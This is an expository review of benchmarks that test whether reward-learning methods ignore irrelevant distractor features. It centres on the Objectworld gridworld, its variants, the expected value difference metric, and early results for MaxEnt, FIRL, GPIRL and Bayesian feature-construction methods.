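# Benchmarks for whether reward learning ignores distractor features

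## Reward learning and the problem of irrelevant features

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or judgements. They produce a reward function, a formula that gives each situation a numerical score, and a program can then search for behaviour that scores highly. These methods exist because success at many tasks is easier to recognise than to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and simple definitions often lead to behaviour that scores highly without doing what anyone wanted.

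Reward learning can mistake an irrelevant feature for one that matters. Any situation has many measurable properties, and a person usually cares about only a few of them. If one of the others happens to correlate with the person's choices, a reward based on it may still fit the evidence well. Since 2011, researchers have built small artificial worlds to find out when this happens. Each world contains properties that don't affect the reward, and the test is whether a method learns to ignore them. The earliest world described here is Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, where only some of the colours affect the reward.

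### The decision problem

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of making one choice after another. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it by five components. The first two are a set of states, such as the squares a robot might stand on, and a set of actions, such as a step north. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a) gives the score for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

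A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for an optimal policy, one with the highest possible value. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, but somebody has to supply the reward.

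A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the distance to the nearest red object. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here each φ is a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature matters and in which direction. A feature is relevant (some papers say causal) if the true reward depends on it. A distractor feature is part of the learner's input, but the true reward does not depend on it, so its correct weight in a weighted sum is zero. Several of the benchmarks use rewards that combine features in ways no weighted sum can express.

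### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of the states and actions as someone does a task. Given a set of demonstrations and a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. One could instead copy the person's actions directly, but Arora and Doshi, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a reward is more portable than a policy. A slight change in how reliably a robot moves can make a copied policy useless, but the goal behind it stays the same. Distractors matter so much in this field because they can make a learned reward less portable.

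People do not act perfectly, so an IRL method needs some model of how demonstrations relate to rewards. The model that recurs throughout the benchmark literature is maximum entropy IRL, or MaxEnt, from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When actions have predictable results, it gives a path ζ the probability

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the derivation: of all the probability distributions that reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations, this one commits itself to the least beyond that. A consequence that Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement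 Learning with Gaussian Processes*, draw out is that the model expects nearly consistent choices where the stakes are high and almost random ones where all options are about equally good.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of driving and 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Distractors can affect the learned weights through the fitting procedure. In each round, the algorithm compares the feature totals in the drivers' routes with the totals predicted by the current weights. If the drivers covered more motorway than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway. It stops when the totals match.

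The rule does not depend on why a feature appears often. If the data had included a count of petrol stations, and the drivers' favourite roads had passed many of them, the petrol-station weight would also have risen. It would fall again only if the weights on other features came to explain the routes better.

### Learning from comparisons

The second kind of evidence is a judgement about which of two trajectories, or stretches of behaviour, is better. Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to many such judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and they did not need to be able to perform the task.

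To turn answers into rewards, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards along each. Only the difference between the totals matters. If it is zero, the model predicts a coin toss; a difference of one unit gives 73 per cent and a difference of three gives 95 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points predicting who will win. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum of −log P(preferred ≻ rejected) over all the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people slip up even when one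 clip is far better.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses demonstrations and comparisons in the same notation. If the person never errs, both can be written as inequalities in which the weighted features of the better path total at least as much as those of the worse one. A comparison supplies one inequality, while a demonstration supplies many because the demonstrated path has to do at least as well as every alternative. For this reason, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights in the paper's example with five queries of each type. With unlimited data the order reversed, because comparisons can also rank paths that no sensible person would demonstrate. Data of any type only narrow the range, and every set of weights still inside it fits the data equally well.

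### How the wrong feature gets the credit

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison during training happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red box. A reward for size and a reward for redness both predict these choices with zero training error, so the fitting procedure has no basis for choosing between them. If the robot is later presented with a large blue box and a small red one, the reward for redness sends it to the red box, which is too small.

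Even careful fitting can produce a reward that depends on irrelevant features, because the data may not show which features matter to the person. A single comparison carries at most one bit of information and does not include the reason for the person's answer. Demonstrations also leave out the reason. In the opening example of *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm follows a curved path across a table. The path might mean that the arm should keep away from the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. As Ziebart and colleagues note, even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every path optimal. Some pairs of features provably cannot be told apart by any demonstration in a given world.

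How serious the problem is depends on why the distractor matches the reward. An independent distractor is generated without regard to the reward, so any match in the data is chance. The irrelevant colours in Objectworld are independent distractors because the objects carrying them are placed at random. A correlated distractor, like the colour of the boxes, varies with the reward throughout the training data but may not do so afterwards. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that such a correlation can arise because the distractor and the relevant feature share a cause, or because of how the data was collected.

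Independent distractors are a problem when data is scarce, and the problem gets worse as their number grows. Suppose a coin toss decides, in each comparison, whether a distractor favours the item the person chose. Over five comparisons, it will favour the chosen item every time with probability 1/32. With twenty such distractors, the chance that at least one does so is about 47 per cent. After twenty comparisons, that chance falls to roughly 1 in 50,000. A perfectly correlated distractor always favours the chosen item, so more data of the same sort will never show that it is irrelevant. The learner needs something else, such as comparisons that break the correlation, a statement of what matters, or a built-in assumption that happens to be right.

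### Measuring the damage

Arora and Doshi explain why it is misleading to score a learned reward by subtracting it from the true one, state by state. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, changes the difference but not the optimal policy. Conversely, two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can lead to quite different behaviour because of the few places where they differ. Counting the states in which two policies choose different actions is not much better, since one wrong action at a critical moment can ruin the whole task.

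The usual measure instead asks how much true reward the mistake costs. It goes by the name of expected value difference, or EVD. Levine and colleagues compute it by finding the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, working out what that policy earns under the true reward, and subtracting this from what the truly optimal policy earns. In symbols, close to those of Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*:

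EVD = V(π★) − V(π̂)

Here π★ is the optimal policy for the true reward, π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward, and V gives each policy's value under the true reward. A perfect score is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) also uses a stochastic version, which replaces π̂ with the policy the method outputs. Levine and colleagues chose not to score randomised policies because doing so would have unfairly disadvantaged methods not built on the MaxEnt model.

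In an invented example with the boxes, the true reward is 10 for fetching a large box and 2 for fetching a small one, γ is 0.9, and the task ends once the robot has a box. The large box is three steps away and the small one is one step away. Fetching the large box is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and fetching the small one is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the optimal policy fetches the large box. The learned reward, however, is 10 for red and 2 for blue. In the training world the large box is red, so the robot fetches it and the EVD is 7.29 − 7.29 = 0. If the colours are swapped, the robot fetches the small red box and the EVD is 7.29 − 1.8 = 5.49.

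The learned reward is the same in both worlds and was wrong from the start, but the error was undetectable in the first. Benchmarks therefore also score a reward in a transfer environment, a freshly generated world with the same true reward. Levine and colleagues evaluated each learned reward in the world where the method had learned it and in four new random ones, repeating each test eight times. They expected methods that had settled on the wrong features to do badly in the new worlds even if they did well in the original one. Similarly, in the theory of Larian and colleagues, even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and an environment that works differently can remove part of it.

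Testing in a new world generated by the same random procedure exposes reliance on an independent distractor, because chance correlations from the training world are unlikely to recur. This test can miss a correlated distractor. If the procedure makes large boxes red, every new world will repeat the pattern and the faulty reward will still score well. The designer has to change the procedure to catch this, as the colour swap does. A poor transfer score also does not prove that a distractor caused the failure. There may have been too few demonstrations, or the method may have been unable to express the true reward.

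### Why the designer chooses the true reward

All of this assumes that someone knows the true reward, which nobody does for a real person. Someone who always picks the large red box may want the space, but may also like red, in which case a reward for redness is not a mistake. Whether a feature is irrelevant is well defined only once the reward is specified, so benchmark designers write a reward themselves to stand in for the human's preferences and hide it from the learner.

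In one task that Tien and colleagues use, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the arm's actions. The joint angles and speeds are therefore distractors. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues give each of five features, including the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug, a weight of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means the feature is irrelevant. Excluding the case where every weight is zero, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences.

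The hidden true reward can also be used to generate the training data. Levine and colleagues sampled demonstrations from a MaxEnt policy for the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used human contractors, but also ran a synthetic judge that always prefers the clip with more true reward. Such data are cheap and reproducible, but more consistent than data from people. Levine and colleagues also recorded human drivers in a highway simulator, but the drivers were demonstrating a rule that the researchers had chosen.

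## Objectworld: a gridworld with relevant and irrelevant colours

Objectworld is a square grid containing coloured objects. The true reward at each cell depends on how close the cell is to objects of two particular colours, and the other colours are distractors. Levine and colleagues introduced it in 2011 to test a new IRL method. They could make the test harder by adding colours, which created more irrelevant features without changing the reward rule.

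Earlier tests were less suited to studying distractors. Levine, Popović and Koltun observed in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that IRL methods generally relied on the user to supply a concise set of features that suited the reward. A test that uses such a set reveals little about irrelevant features, because a person has already removed most of them. Their own method started from a large collection of simple features and combined the relevant ones with a logical "and".

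In a supplement to that work, Levine and colleagues compared its method with others on a simulated highway. One of the others, MMPBoost, could construct new features but could not discard irrelevant ones. The expert driver averaged a speed of 2.41, on a scale starting at 1, while MMPBoost's policy averaged 1.07. Levine and colleagues attributed this failure to the number of distractors, but every method faced the same highway features, so the results could not show how many distractors were needed to cause it.

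### Building the world

An Objectworld is an N × N grid in which each cell is a state. The main experiments used N = 32, or 1,024 cells. The agent can step in any of the four directions or stay put, and each of these five actions has a 30 per cent chance of moving it in a different, random direction.

Objects occupy randomly chosen cells, and each has an inner and an outer colour from a palette of C colours. Alger's (2017) Python version picks the two colours independently, with every colour equally likely. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) does the same. An object's outer colour therefore does not help predict its inner colour.

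The learner receives a list of features for each cell, not a picture of the grid. The features can be continuous or discrete. The continuous form has 2C numbers, which give the straight-line distances from the cell to the nearest object with each outer colour and the nearest object with each inner colour. The discrete form replaces each distance with N yes/no features, one for each whole number d from 1 to N, which record whether the distance is less than d. This makes 2CN features in all. If the nearest object with a green outer colour is 2.2 cells away on a 32 × 32 grid, the features for d = 1 and d = 2 are "no" and the other thirty are "yes".

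### The reward rule

Only two of the 2C distances affect the reward. Write d₁ for the distance to the nearest object with outer colour 1, and d₂ for the distance to the nearest object with outer colour 2. The rule is:

- positive if d₁ ≤ 3 and d₂ ≤ 2
- negative if d₁ ≤ 3 and d₂ > 2
- zero if d₁ > 3

Levine and colleagues specify only the signs. Most later papers use +1, −1 and 0, and the examples below do too.

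Suppose outer colour 1 is red and outer colour 2 is blue. A red object stands at column 3, row 3, and a blue one at column 6, row 3, with no others nearby. Four cells then score as follows:

| Cell (column, row) | Distance to red | Distance to blue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1 |
| (3, 5) | 2.0 | 3.6 | −1 |
| (6, 4) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (9, 9) | 8.5 | 6.7 | 0 |

Being close to red is bad unless blue is also close, and being close to blue alone gives no reward. The objects' inner colours don't affect the reward of any cell.

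No weighted sum of separate "near red" and "near blue" features can reproduce this rule. A cell near neither colour has reward 0, so the sum's constant term must be 0. A cell near only red has reward −1, so the weight on red must be −1, and a cell near only blue has reward 0, so the weight on blue must be 0. The sum then predicts −1 for a cell near both, where the true reward is +1. The pattern is still fairly simple for a method that can combine features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) points out that cells with different rewards form separate clusters when plotted by their distances to the two relevant colours.

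Objectworld therefore tests whether a method can both ignore the irrelevant colours and represent an interaction between the relevant ones. A linear method can fail even when it gives every distractor zero weight.

### Counting the distractors

With C colours there are 2C distances, of which two are relevant and 2C − 2 are not. The irrelevant ones are the C inner-colour distances and the C − 2 remaining outer-colour distances. On a 32 × 32 grid the totals are:

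| Colours (C) | Distances | Irrelevant distances | Yes/no features | Yes/no features for irrelevant colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 128 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 256 | 192 |
| 12 | 24 | 22 | 768 | 704 |

Levine and colleagues ran one set of experiments with two colours and between 4 and 128 demonstrations. To test the effect of distractors, they ran another with 32 demonstrations and between 2 and 12 colours. Each demonstration was a path of length 8, so 32 of them contain at most 256 different cells, a quarter of the grid. With twelve colours and the discrete features, the learner had to use these demonstrations to find the few relevant features among 768. Their proposed method remained accurate across the whole range of colours.

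Most of the 64 yes/no features for the two relevant colours are also unnecessary, since the reward changes only at a distance of about 3 from red and about 2 from blue. Using the wrong threshold for the right colour is a milder mistake than using the wrong colour. A learned reward that changes at 4 cells from red is wrong in a ring of cells around each red object, but it still depends on the right objects in every new world.

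### Chance matches between colours

The irrelevant colours are independent distractors, but they can still correlate with the reward in any one world, and the two-coloured objects make this more likely. For example, wherever an object with a red outside and a green inside is both the nearest red-outside object and the nearest green-inside object, the two distances are equal. A demonstrator who avoids the object because of its red outside also avoids its green inside, so which colour matters cannot be inferred from paths there.

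More objects usually separate the colours, but not always. Suppose that k objects have outer colour 1. Whatever inner colour one of them has, each of the other k − 1 has the same inner colour with probability 1/C. The probability that all k share an inner colour is therefore

(1/C)ᵏ⁻¹ = C^−(k−1)

This is 1/4 with two colours and three such objects, 1/16 with two colours and five objects, and 1/144 with twelve colours and three objects.

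Suppose that all the red objects are green inside. Every cell close to red is then also close to a green inside. The reverse need not hold, because green may also appear inside objects with other outer colours. A demonstrator who walks straight past one of those objects provides evidence that green is harmless. The two distances are equal over the whole grid only if no other object is green inside. In a world with n objects, this has probability

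C^−(k−1) × (1 − 1/C)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For two colours, three red objects and fifteen objects in total, the result is about 1 in 16,000. Adding colours can make such exact duplicates more common if the number of objects stays the same. With fifteen objects and twelve colours, there are on average 1.25 red objects. If there is exactly one, there is about a 30 per cent chance that no other object has the same inner colour, in which case no demonstration in that world can distinguish the two features. The 2011 paper does not give the number of objects in its worlds, so it is hard to know how often this happened in its experiments.

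Testing the learned reward in a new world reveals the mistake. Suppose a method has learned to penalise green insides, and the new world has three red objects. With two colours, the chance that all three are green inside again is 1/8, and the chance that this happens in all of four such worlds is 1 in 4,096. When a red object isn't green inside, the learned reward gives no penalty for approaching it, so the policy may walk through cells with negative true reward, which raises the EVD.

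This depends on redrawing the colours as well as the positions. If each object moved to a new cell but kept its pair of colours, every red object would still be green inside and the faulty reward would still work. Choi and Kim sampled both locations and colours for their transfer worlds in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Rusu and colleagues describe their four transfer worlds as having the same number of objects in different locations. If those objects kept their colours, the test would be less likely than the original to catch this kind of error.

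### Later versions

Levine and colleagues published their code as a MATLAB toolbox, and some later researchers built on it. For example, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2017), in *dgp irl*, tell users of their program to download the toolbox first. Other researchers wrote their own versions, and worlds that differ in important ways now share the name Objectworld.

The number of colours on each object affects the distractor count most directly. Choi and Kim gave each object a single colour. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe one distance per colour, with no inner colours. This leaves C − 2 irrelevant distances instead of 2C − 2. At twelve colours there are 10 distractors instead of 22, and at two colours there are none. Their Objectworld curves use two colours, so they show how well a method learns the reward rule,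 not whether it ignores irrelevant colours. Wulfmeier and colleagues ran separate tests with more distractors. Removing the inner colours also removes chance matches between two colours on the same object, leaving only those that arise when different objects are close together.

Choi and Kim also changed the reward, replacing "within" with "less than". A cell scores 1 if it is less than 3 from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2, and −2 if it is less than 3 from colour 1 only. The yes/no features record whether a distance is less than a whole number, so their rule needs exactly two of them. If "within 3 cells" includes a distance of exactly 3, no single yes/no feature captures it, because "less than 3" leaves out cells at exactly 3 and "less than 4" adds cells at 3.2 and 3.6. With straight-line distances, the stricter rule also shrinks the area close enough to a colour 2 object from 13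 cells to 9.

Alger's code uses straight-line distance for the features but counts horizontal and vertical steps for the reward. A cell two columns and two rows from a red object is 2.8 cells away in a straight line but four steps away, which is outside the reward's limit of 3. A cell three columns away in the same row is farther in a straight line but within the limit. Two cells can therefore have identical features but different true rewards, so no method that uses these features can be right about both. For example, both cells might have their nearest red object at a straight-line distance of 2.8, while only one has a second red object three columns away in the same row.

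The two versions also treat missing colours differently. If no object has a particular colour, Alger's code sets the distance to 0, the same value as for a cell that contains an object of that colour. Rusu and colleagues use a number larger than any distance on the grid, so a missing colour looks far away. The difference hardly matters with two colours and fifteen objects, as in Alger's example. With twelve colours and fifteen objects, any given outer colour would be missing about 27 per cent of the time.

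Several later papers use small worlds with few distractors. In *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ju (2019) chose Objectworld partly because the true and learned rewards can be drawn as maps and compared by eye. Ju describes it as having many irrelevant features, but tested with only two colours, which gives two irrelevant distances. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) also uses two colours, with four distances in total. *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions* (2019) varies the positive reward from 0.5 to 1 because it studies how the value of each cell changes with the reward.

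*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) departs furthest from the original. Its "ObjectWorld" has four actions and sixteen yes/no features that encode the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. Its rewards are weighted sums of these features, with, for example, a positive weight for red being nearest and a negative weight for blue. A linear method could represent these rewards exactly, so this version lacks the interaction that made the original difficult.

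| Version | Colours on each object | Features | Rewards | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Inner and outer | 2C distances or 2CN yes/no | Signs only | 32 × 32 |
| Choi and Kim | One | CN yes/no | 1, −2, 0 | 32 × 32 |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | One | C distances or CN yes/no | Signs only | 32 × 32 |
| Alger | Inner and outer | 2C distances or 2CN yes/no | 1, −1, 0 | 10 × 10, 15 objects |
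| Ju | Inner and outer | 2C distances or 2CN yes/no | 1, −1, 0 | 10 × 10, 25 objects |
| Rusu and colleagues | Inner and outer | 2C distances | 1, −1, 0 | 32 × 32, 8 to 50 objects |

### Comparing results between papers

Comparing EVD scores is informative for methods tested in the same version of Objectworld, but much less informative across papers, because EVD is measured in units of reward and so depends on the numbers in the reward rule. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of +1, −1 and 0, the best possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the worst is −10, so the EVD from any starting cell is at most 20. A penalty of −2 raises the limit to 30. Ju uses the same discount factor and rewards as the first example but reports an EVD of 48.9 for maximum entropy IRL. That is above the limit of 20, so it must be on a different scale, perhaps a total over many starting cells. Choi and Kim average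 over all starting cells.

The demonstrations also differ. When Choi and Kim varied the number of colours, they supplied 50 paths of length 20, about four times as much data as the 32 paths of length 8 in the 2011 experiments. Levine and colleagues sampled from a MaxEnt policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues made 30 per cent of the demonstrator's actions random, and Alger's example uses a demonstrator that always chooses the best action.

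The density of objects changes the task even when the rule is the same. In a world like Ju's, with 25 two-coloured objects on 100 cells, roughly three cells in four are close enough to both relevant colours to earn +1. An agent can do well there by standing still, so learning a reward based on the wrong colour may lower its return very little. With two colours on the 32 × 32 grid of Rusu and colleagues, the proportion falls to about one cell in eight with 50 objects and one in 200 with 8. The agent then needs to know which colours to look for to find a positive cell.

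## First results: linear, tree-based and Gaussian process learners

Between 2008 and 2013, researchers tried several ways to keep irrelevant features out of a learned reward. A method can give such a feature a weight of zero, leave it out of the composite features it builds, or treat two states that differ only in that feature as the same. Levine and colleagues designed Objectworld to test a method of the last kind, GPIRL, which did very well on it. It is hard to say how much of GPIRL's lead over linear methods came from ignoring the distractors, because linear methods would have failed on this reward rule even without them.

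### Linear weights and the Laplace prior

Linear MaxEnt treats distractors like any other feature. It adjusts every weight until the model's expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations. A finite set of demonstrations almost never has exactly the distractor total that a zero weight predicts, so the fitted weight moves away from zero to account for some of the difference.

This problem grows slowly with the number of features. Ziebart and colleagues note that the error in the feature totals depends only on the logarithm of that number. For features between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every feature at once) gives

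m = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

as a number of demonstrations that keeps all K averages within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, going from 128 features to 768, as Objectworld does between two colours and twelve, raises m by only about 21 per cent.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals also earns as much true reward as the demonstrator. This guarantee holds even if the learned reward gives some weight to distractors, but it applies only in the world where the demonstrations took place.

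Levine and colleagues also tested MaxEnt/Lp, a variant that adds a Laplace prior, which is a probability distribution over weights with a sharp peak at zero. The prior subtracts τ|w| from the fitting score for each weight w, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising a weight slightly from zero improves the fit at a rate equal to the gap between the feature's demonstrated and predicted totals, but increases the penalty at a rate of τ. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless the gap is larger than τ.

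Suppose τ is 0.5. If the demonstrators pass close to green 3.2 times per path and the model predicts 3.0 with the green weight at zero, the gap of 0.2 is below τ, so green drops out. If they pass close to red 1.4 fewer times per path than predicted, red gets a negative weight. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire showing that this penalty arises when the model has to match each total only to within a margin of error. The drawback is that a relevant feature also drops out if the demonstrations hardly ever involve it.

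### FIRL and its regression tree

In 2010, Levine and colleagues built FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) to combine simple features with a logical "and". It alternates between two steps. The optimisation step searches for a reward in every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal while staying close to what the current features can express. The fitting step approximates those rewards with a regression tree, which uses a sequence of yes/no questions to divide the states into groups and gives each group one value.

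In Objectworld, a tree might test whether a red object is less than 4 cells away and, if so, whether a blue object is less than 3 cells away. The states that pass both tests form a group, and "near red and near blue" becomes a feature in the next round. A distractor has no effect on the learned reward if the tree never tests it.

FIRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, which makes it vulnerable to distractors when the demonstrations contain mistakes. If the demonstrator moves towards a bad cell by accident, the optimisation step has to find rewards that justify the move. The tree then needs extra questions to distinguish that part of the grid from similar places, and a question about an irrelevant colour may be enough to distinguish them.

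### GPIRL and its feature weights

GPIRL, or Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning, can represent far more kinds of reward than a weighted sum can. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance of each pair of values. Two states whose rewards have a high covariance probably have similar rewards, while a covariance close to zero means that knowing one reward helps little in predicting the other.

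The basic kernel in GPIRL is

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ [ λ₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)² ] )

where x and x′ are the feature values of two states, β sets how widely rewards vary overall, and each λ is a weight that the method learns for one feature. These weights work differently from those in a weighted sum. A large λ doesn't mean that a feature is good or bad, only that the reward can change quickly when the feature changes. If λ is zero, the feature has dropped out of the formula.

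Take two invented Objectworld cells. Both are 2 cells from red and 1 from blue, but cell A is 1 cell from green and cell B is 9 cells away. Only green distinguishes them, and the squared difference is 64, so with β = 1 the kernel value is exp(−32λ), where λ is the weight on green. If the method has inferred a reward of 1 at A and knows nothing else, its prediction for B equals the kernel value:

| Weight on green | Predicted reward at B |
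|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.5 on green, the reward at A does not affect the estimate at B, so the method would need demonstrations near both. With a weight of 0.001, green has almost no effect, and the reward at A carries over to B. A third cell differs from A only in being 5 cells from red. With a weight of 0.5 on red, the kernel value between this cell and A is about 0.11, so their rewards can be quite different.

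Ordinary Gaussian process regression learns from observed values of the function. Demonstrations contain actions but no rewards, so GPIRL has to infer the rewards and the weights together. Levine and colleagues choose a set of n states, usually those that the demonstrations visit plus some random ones, and call their unknown rewards u. The method then searches for the u, β and λs that maximise

log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ | X)

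where D is the demonstrations, θ stands for β and the λs, and X is the features of the n chosen states. The first term is the MaxEnt probability of the demonstrated actions. It depends on the reward r in every state, which the method fills in from the chosen states with r = K_ru K⁻¹u. Here K contains the kernel values between chosen states, and K_ru contains those between all states and the chosen ones. The same formula predicts rewards in a new world from the features of its cells.

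The second term measures how plausible the rewards are under the Gaussian process:

log P(u, θ | X) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ)

The first part is low when states that the kernel treats as similar have different rewards. The second part, which uses the determinant |K|, favours kernels that treat many states as similar. For cells A and B with β = 1, the two parts add up as follows:

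| Treatment of green | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (kernel value 0.97) | 0.9 | −31.9 |
| Counted (kernel value near 0) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the demonstrations suggest that A and B are equally good, ignoring green scores 1.9 higher, which makes it nearly seven times as probable before any prior on the weights. If they suggest that one is good and the other bad, ignoring green scores far worse. The method can thus discard a feature that nobody has labelled irrelevant, if the demonstrations include enough cases where the feature changes and the behaviour doesn't.

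Levine and colleagues add a penalty to push more weights towards zero. They tried several and got the best results by subtracting

log(λ₁ + 1) + … + log(λₖ + 1)

from the score. A single weight of 10 costs 2.4, while ten weights of 1 cost 6.9 in total, so the penalty favours relying heavily on a few features. It is no help in choosing between a relevant feature and a distractor that have the same value in every state. In that case the kernel depends only on the sum of their two weights, and the penalty is lowest when one of them has all of it, but which one makes no difference to the score.

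Zero weights also created a technical problem. If two of the chosen states differ only in features with zero weight, they become identical under the kernel, so |K| falls to zero and −½ log|K| becomes infinite. The method could then get an unlimited score by ignoring every feature and setting every reward to zero. Levine and colleagues explain in their conference poster that noise and the observed values prevent this in ordinary regression. In GPIRL they assume a little noise in the features of the chosen states, which adds 0.01 to each expected squared difference. They also subtract ½ tr(K⁻²) from the score, a penalty that becomes very large when one chosen state is nearly redundant.

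For continuous distances, Levine and colleagues used a modified kernel that passes each feature through an S-shaped curve. The curve stretches one part of the feature's range and compresses the rest, which suits a reward that changes abruptly at a distance of 2 or 3 cells and is flat elsewhere. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, especially with this kernel, so they restarted it from several random points.

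### Switching features off

In 2013, Choi and Kim kept FIRL's logical combinations of features but replaced its tree with a Bayesian model. Their reward is a weighted sum of composite features such as "near colour 1 and not near colour 2". Each simple yes/no feature has a switch, and a feature whose switch is off can't appear in any composite. The number of composites is not fixed in advance. The method samples switches, composites and weights together, in proportion to their joint probability given the demonstrations.

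When the method reconsiders one switch, the odds of "on" against "off" are

(L_on / L_off) × (b₁ + s) / (b₂ + M − s)

where L is the probability of the demonstrations with the switch in each position, s is the number of other switches that are on, M is the number of simple features, and b₁ and b₂ are settings chosen in advance. Suppose there are 128 features, three others are on, and both settings are 1. The last fraction is then 4/126, so turning on a new feature has to make the demonstrations more than 30 times as probable before "on" becomes the likelier position. A distractor that fits one or two odd steps will usually fall short.

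Unlike FIRL, this method doesn't require perfect demonstrations, because its model gives every action some probability. But it can still only express rewards built from logical combinations of the supplied features, which Wulfmeier and colleagues describe as a limited set of nonlinear rewards. GPIRL's weights are harder to interpret than a list of conditions.

### Results on Objectworld

In the two-colour worlds, GPIRL learned rewards that performed as well as the true one when it had 16 or more demonstrations. This held in both the training and transfer worlds, with yes/no features and with continuous distances. Its performance did not drop when Levine and colleagues added colours.

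MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more demonstrations but consistently did worse than GPIRL. The Laplace prior helped MaxEnt, but not enough to match GPIRL, and Levine and colleagues attribute the remaining error to MaxEnt's inability to represent nonlinear rewards. MaxEnt did even worse with continuous distances, where a weighted sum can't represent a threshold at 3 cells, let alone the interaction between colours. FIRL was tested only with yes/no features because it can't use continuous ones. Five older methods, including MMPBoost, did worse than all of these.

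Levine and colleagues think FIRL probably struggled because the demonstrations were imperfect. A map of one reward it learned shows an unnecessarily complicated pattern under which the demonstrator's mistakes would have been optimal. They sampled the demonstrations from the MaxEnt model, which the GPIRL and MaxEnt learners assume but FIRL doesn't, so the comparison favoured GPIRL for a reason unrelated to distractors.

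Choi and Kim's experiments partly remove this advantage. They ran one set of tests with optimal demonstrations and another in which the demonstrator sometimes acted at random, with an error setting of 0.2. Each set used ten training worlds, each with ten transfer worlds. FIRL did worse than Choi and Kim's method even with optimal demonstrations, so noise can't be its only weakness. They attribute the result to FIRL's tree, which puts each state in only one group, whereas their method can apply several composite features to the same state. Their method matched GPIRL on the optimal demonstrations and beat it on the noisy ones.

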